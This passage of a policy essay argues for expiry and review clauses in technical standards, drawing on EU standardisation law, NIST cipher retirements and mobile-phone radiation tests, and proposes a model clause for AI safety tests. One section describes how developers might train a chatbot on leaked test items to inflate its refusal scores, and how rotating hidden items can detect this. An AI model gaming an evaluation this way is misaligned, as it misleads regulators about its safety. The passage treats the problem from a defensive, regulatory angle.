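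The EU's standardisation law, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), required the Commission to evaluate by January 2015 how one of the law's procedures affected the time needed to issue requests for standards. A wider report was due by the end of 2015, but the European Commission's *The implementation of the Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 from 2013 to 2015* (2016) is dated 1 June 2016. That first evaluation found "overall no major problem", according to the European Commission's *Standardisation*. Nine years later, the second evaluation concluded that the process was much too slow. The Commission proposed a replacement in October 2026, almost 14 years after the regulation began to apply. A review clause can therefore lead to a frank assessment, but it does not guarantee that the assessment or the revision will happen quickly.

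The EU code of practice for advanced AI models should be reviewed at least every two years, but it sets shorter intervals for the companies that sign it. They must reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, and normally update their reports on their most capable models every six months. They must act sooner if, for example, a serious incident undermines their earlier reasons for considering a model safe.

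California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, a state agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as those that determine which models it covers. But the definitions change only if legislators amend the law.

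### Expiry dates for standards and ciphers

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) also expects a review every five years, and a standard that nobody has revised or reaffirmed within ten years automatically loses its status as an American National Standard. Reaffirming the same text restarts the ten-year period, so the rule mainly removes forgotten standards. The rule also has no effect on a regulation that incorporated the old edition. US workplace safety rules still cited ANSI standards from the 1960s half a century later.

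ISO has a stricter rule for a preliminary kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification. It lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once for up to three more. After that, ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. This rule would suit an AI test that a committee needs quickly but does not yet trust.

The cipher DES shows what can happen when a government regularly reviews a standard but sets no fixed end date. The US government adopted DES in 1977 and reviewed it about every five years. It reaffirmed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993, although the key stayed at 56 bits while computers got faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The government still reaffirmed DES in 1999, though only for older systems, and withdrew it in 2005.

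NIST, the US standards agency, now tends to announce end dates years in advance:

| Method | Announcement | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Triple DES, a strengthened form of DES | 2019 | End of 2023, for encrypting new data |
| SHA-1, which makes short digital fingerprints of files | 2022 | End of 2030 |
| RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break | Draft of 2024 | 2035, with weaker versions discouraged after 2030 |

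A fixed end date lets firms plan and puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the old method, but it can still come late. Researchers published the first serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and others produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. NIST had restricted some uses before then, but its final date for ending SHA-1 use is 2030, 25 years after the 2005 attack.

Cryptographers can often predict roughly when a cipher will become too weak, because they can estimate how long an attack would take from the length of the key and the speed of computers. Nobody has a comparable way to predict when 1,000 typed requests will stop being an adequate test of an AI system. NIST also had a better cipher available when it retired DES.

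The Commission's request for AI standards expires on 28 February 2027, but it sets no end date for the standards developed under it. The committee or legislators would have to set any expiry date for the tests.

### Taking away a standard's legal effect

Under Article 11 (*Formal objections to harmonised standards*) of the European Union's 2012 regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission consults national officials or other experts, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. It can also ask for a revision. A laboratory, consumer group or company that discovers a problem has to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

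Few objections get that far. The European Commission's *Notification system* lists 43 between June 2013 and December 2025, about three or four a year. There are roughly 3,600 harmonised standards, so about one in a thousand faces an objection each year. Some standards were already old when the objection came. The standard for protective face masks drew one in November 2023, 14 years after its last amendment. The standard for concrete aggregates, last amended in 2008, drew one in 2015 and another in 2025.

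A dispute about mobile phones shows how the procedure works. Laboratories test a phone's radiation by measuring how much energy a model of the human body absorbs, which depends heavily on the phone's distance from the model. In July 2014 France objected that the standard did not properly reflect how people use and carry phones, according to the European Commission (2016). The Commission decided 21 months later, in April 2016. EFTA's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/537* (2016) records the outcome as publication "with a restriction". Laboratories could no longer leave any gap between the phone and the model when measuring exposure of the limbs, and could leave only a few millimetres for the trunk.

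A new edition followed in 2017, and by October 2020 France had objected to that one too. The French authorities argued that people now used phones for games, music and video calls, and handled them in ways nobody had foreseen. With a connected headset or watch, a phone could also transmit while in a pocket close to the body. As with smokers who cover filter holes, the problem was the test's assumptions about the user. The standards body amended the test in 2023. The European Commission then cited the amended version but delayed withdrawing the old one so that manufacturers could adapt.

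Such delays are normal and can be long. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission (2025) replaced three other radio standards but kept the old editions in legal effect for 18 months, until 11 June 2027. If firms can use an old edition for D years after a new one appears, the average age of the oldest usable threat model is L + D + T/2. With a six-year lag (L), an 18-month transition (D) and a five-year cycle (T), that average is ten years.

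The 2025 evaluation called the objection procedure "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, proposes in its position paper *From delay to delivery* (2025) that governments send their officials to the committees first and use the procedure only as a last resort. That would probably resolve some disputes sooner. But it would also move the disputes back into the committees, where companies have more experts, and the possibility of losing the citation is one of the few reasons a committee has to listen.

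### The proposal to cut six years to four

The Commission's proposal of October 2026 deals mainly with the drafting lag, which, judging by the formula, seems to be the right target. If a cut from six years to four took two full years off the lag, the average threat model on a five-year cycle would be 6.5 years old instead of 8.5. That would be a real improvement, but the model would still be old by AI standards.

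The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let other standards organisations help where the need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EUbusiness reports that firms could also use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is finished. For AI, these interim documents may matter more than the two years. An interim test released after one year and replaced on a five-year cycle would have a threat model 3.5 years old on average.

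The four-year estimate is the Commission's own, and there is reason to doubt it. The 2012 regulation also aimed to speed up the work, but the 2025 evaluation found it only "moderately effective" in doing so. Orgalim points out that committees account for only about half the time. The rest is spent writing the request and citing the finished standard, both of which depend heavily on the Commission. Orgalim wants a binding limit of 9 to 12 months for writing requests.

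Orgalim also proposes shortening three voting periods, which would save up to 12 weeks, and dropping translation during drafting, which would save up to eight more. Together these changes would cut the lag by up to about 0.4 years. Its proposal to let committees amend one part of a standard without reopening the whole series could help more with outdated tests. Orgalim mentions anecdotal cases in which Europe took up to ten years to adopt the latest ISO version of a standard.

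Faster work may give large firms more influence. An interim document probably goes through fewer rounds of comment, and the Commission could turn to an industry consortium that has a test ready. The proposal includes some protection against this. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation.

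### The American limits on radio exposure

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, adopted its limits on human exposure to radio waves in 1996. It based them on recommendations that two expert bodies had published in 1986 and 1992, so part of the scientific basis was already ten years old. The limits had no expiry date. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised the FCC to reassess the limit for phones and how laboratories tested them, because the tests allowed a gap between the phone and the body, while people often carried phones against the body.

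The FCC opened an inquiry in 2013 and closed it in December 2019 without changing the limits. Environmental groups and others sued, and in August 2021 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the FCC had not adequately explained why the limits still protected people from harms other than cancer. The FCC had relied on brief statements from the Food and Drug Administration that gave little reasoning. The court ordered the FCC to explain why it was keeping its testing procedure, and to address children, long-term exposure, the environment and the spread of wireless devices since 1996.

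The court left the limits in force without finding them unsafe. It took no position on the scientific debate and accepted the FCC's treatment of the evidence on cancer. An old limit can still be a good one, and revising it doesn't always make it stricter. In 2005, one of the two expert bodies replaced its recommended phone limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue, with 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams. The new limit is generally more lenient because averaging over more tissue evens out the hot spots.

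A simple sunset clause might have made things worse, because phones would have had no exposure limit if the FCC missed the date. The FCC could also have renewed the limits every five years with the same brief explanation. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons by a fixed date, in enough detail for a court to check them, would have helped more. Instead, 25 years passed before a court told the agency to give those reasons.

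### What temporary laws have achieved

Most research on sunset clauses concerns legislation, and little of it measures whether the clauses keep technical tests current. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws are most useful when legislators face a new risk and expect to learn more soon. They can act early without being stuck with a mistake. His argument fits AI evaluation well, since nobody knows which of today's tests will still be useful in five years.

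In practice, legislators often renew laws with sunset clauses or stop paying attention to them. Thirty-six American states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that would close public agencies unless legislators voted to keep them. By 1990 about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Sofia Ranchordás, who studies sunset clauses and experimental laws, argues that both need to be evaluated against criteria set in advance. Without such criteria, reviewers can justify renewing almost anything.

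Renewals also attract lobbyists. Rebecca Kysar, writing about US tax law in 2006, argued that expiry dates give interest groups and politicians repeated occasions to bargain, with firms lobbying or making campaign contributions each time a tax break comes up for renewal. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Committees that write standards face a similar problem. A consumer group that follows 60 standards must deal with 12 renewals a year on a five-year cycle and 30 on a two-year cycle. A large company can hire more people to handle the extra renewals, but the consumer group probably cannot.

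Letting a rule expire can be more dangerous than renewing it without a careful review. A US law that set security rules for about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Federal inspections stopped, and two years later Congress had still not restored them. Companies could then save money by doing less to secure their plants, so the lapse rewarded the least careful ones.

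A harmonised standard can lapse without ending the public's legal protection if the legal duty to make a safe product continues and only the presumption of conformity ends. Companies would lose a convenience, so they would have a strong reason to help finish the new edition on time. This is the best argument for putting a sunset clause on the presumption and not on the duty. It works less well if regulators have too few staff to examine each company's own evidence, because they may then accept weak evidence.

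Manufacturers object that expiry dates create uncertainty, and Orgalim asks for enough time to adapt whenever a standard changes. The objection is fair for products with long development times, but a date announced four years ahead is easier to plan for than a sudden withdrawal after an accident. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the next test will contain, so early drafts would help firms more than a later expiry date.

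### Updating a test between editions

A standard can set a duty and leave the details of the test to a public document that experts can change quickly. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to repair every software flaw on a public list by the listed date. CISA has since added flaws as it learned that attackers were using them, without rewriting the order. An AI standard could similarly require a system to withstand the attacks listed in a document that a public testing institute keeps up to date. The time needed to add a new attack to the test could then fall from years to weeks.

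Whoever maintains the list would have considerable power, and companies would lobby that body instead of the committee. It may also be unclear when a longer list amounts to a new legal obligation. European judges have not settled the similar question of whether the Commission could relax the diesel NOx limit through its test procedure. A law could reduce the problem by stating which kinds of attack the institute may add and how long companies have to respond.

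Hidden test items make it harder for companies to train on the test, and regularly replacing some of them limits the damage from leaks. Comparing results on old and new items can also show whether a leak has happened. Suppose a chatbot refuses 97 per cent of 500 old requests and 88 per cent of 500 new ones of the same difficulty. The standard error of the difference is √(0.97 × 0.03/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500), or about 1.6 percentage points. The nine-point gap is more than five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer may have trained the chatbot on the old requests.

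In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about 1,000 new problems in the style of a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well as on the originals. But new questions, like those in China's monthly updates to its question banks, do not by themselves extend a test to new kinds of threat.

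An incident can reveal a threat that no committee had considered, but it can also lead to a hasty remedy. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and nine days later the US aviation regulator issued an emergency order that reminded pilots how to respond to a fault in the flight controls. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The regulator had responded quickly to the first crash, but it had not yet understood how dangerous the design was. An incident should therefore prompt a review of the threat model, and regulators may need to restrict the product until the review is finished.

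Monitoring products after sale can find problems before there is an accident. Authorities can buy a product and repeat the official test. According to Europalov (2025), France did this with the iPhone 12 and told the Commission in October 2023 that it was withdrawing the phone from its market because the phone exceeded the 2017 standard's exposure limit for limbs. Apple blamed the French testing protocol but issued a software update. Repeating the test can catch a product that fails it, but finding flaws in the test itself requires data from ordinary use, such as readings from cars' fuel monitors. AI companies have similar data in their logs, though sharing it would raise questions of privacy and trade secrets.

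Benchmark publishers could also agree in advance on when to retire a test, for example if its questions leak or if checks show that many of its answers are wrong. A high score alone should have different consequences for different tests. If every chatbot refuses all 200 requests for a poison, the test no longer helps compare chatbots, but it should stay as a minimum check because a later model might fail it. If every model succeeds at a set of dangerous hacking tasks, developers can no longer use the test to argue that their models lack the ability. They would need a harder test or evidence that their safeguards work.

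### A model clause

The following clause combines these methods for an AI safety test that gives a presumption of conformity. Nobody has tried the whole combination, and its numbers are judgements that a legislator could change. In the EU, the clause would probably have to go into the new standardisation regulation or the AI Act, because a committee cannot decide how long its own standard has legal effect.

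1. *The standard states its threat model, and the date on which the committee last checked it against current evidence.* Outsiders can then see what the test leaves out. If GSM's designers had written down that a false base station was too expensive for an attacker, anybody could have pointed to the ones on sale by the late 1990s.

2. *The presumption of conformity ends when that check is four years old. The legal duties of the manufacturer continue.* The four years run from the check and not from publication, so slow drafting uses up part of the standard's legal life. A committee that took six years would have to check its threat model again before publishing. With a one-year lag and a new edition at each expiry, the average age would be 1 + 3/2, or 2.5 years. A test for a slow-changing threat could have a longer limit.

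3. *To renew the standard, the committee publishes evidence that the test still tells safe systems from dangerous ones. Testers whom the companies neither choose nor pay gather this evidence.* This prevents renewal by default. The testers would try attacks that have appeared since the last check on systems that passed. The rule on payment follows from the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat. It would need public money or a levy on the industry.

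4. *A public testing institute, a member state or the European Parliament can demand an early review after a serious incident outside the threat model, or if an attack becomes ten times cheaper than the standard assumed. The authority decides within 90 days whether to restrict the presumption.* At present only governments and the Parliament can start a formal objection, and the first French one took 21 months. The cost trigger would suit cyberattacks better than harms such as bad medical advice, which have no obvious price.

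5. *The institute keeps part of the test secret, replaces a quarter of the secret items every six months and publishes the difference between scores on old and new items.* Every secret item would be replaced within two years. The institute must also keep the new items about as difficult as the old ones, or the comparison will mean little.

6. *If the new edition is late, the authority may extend the presumption once, for up to 12 months. Every certificate issued in that time lists the known threats that the test does not cover.* The extension prevents a sudden gap, and the list warns buyers not to rely too much on a pass. After 12 months, companies would have to prove compliance in another way. Small firms would find that hardest, so the authority should have an interim test ready for them.

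7. *A product that has already passed keeps its presumption for 12 months after a new edition, unless a review finds an urgent danger.* This gives manufacturers time to adapt, at the cost of letting some products rely on an older threat model. Software companies can often change a product faster than phone makers can, so 12 months may be generous for AI.

8. *The committee publishes its members' names and employers, its votes and its reasons for each renewal.* More frequent renewals mean more chances to lobby. If a company persuades the committee to drop an attack from the test, the public should at least be able to see who asked for the change and what reason they gave.
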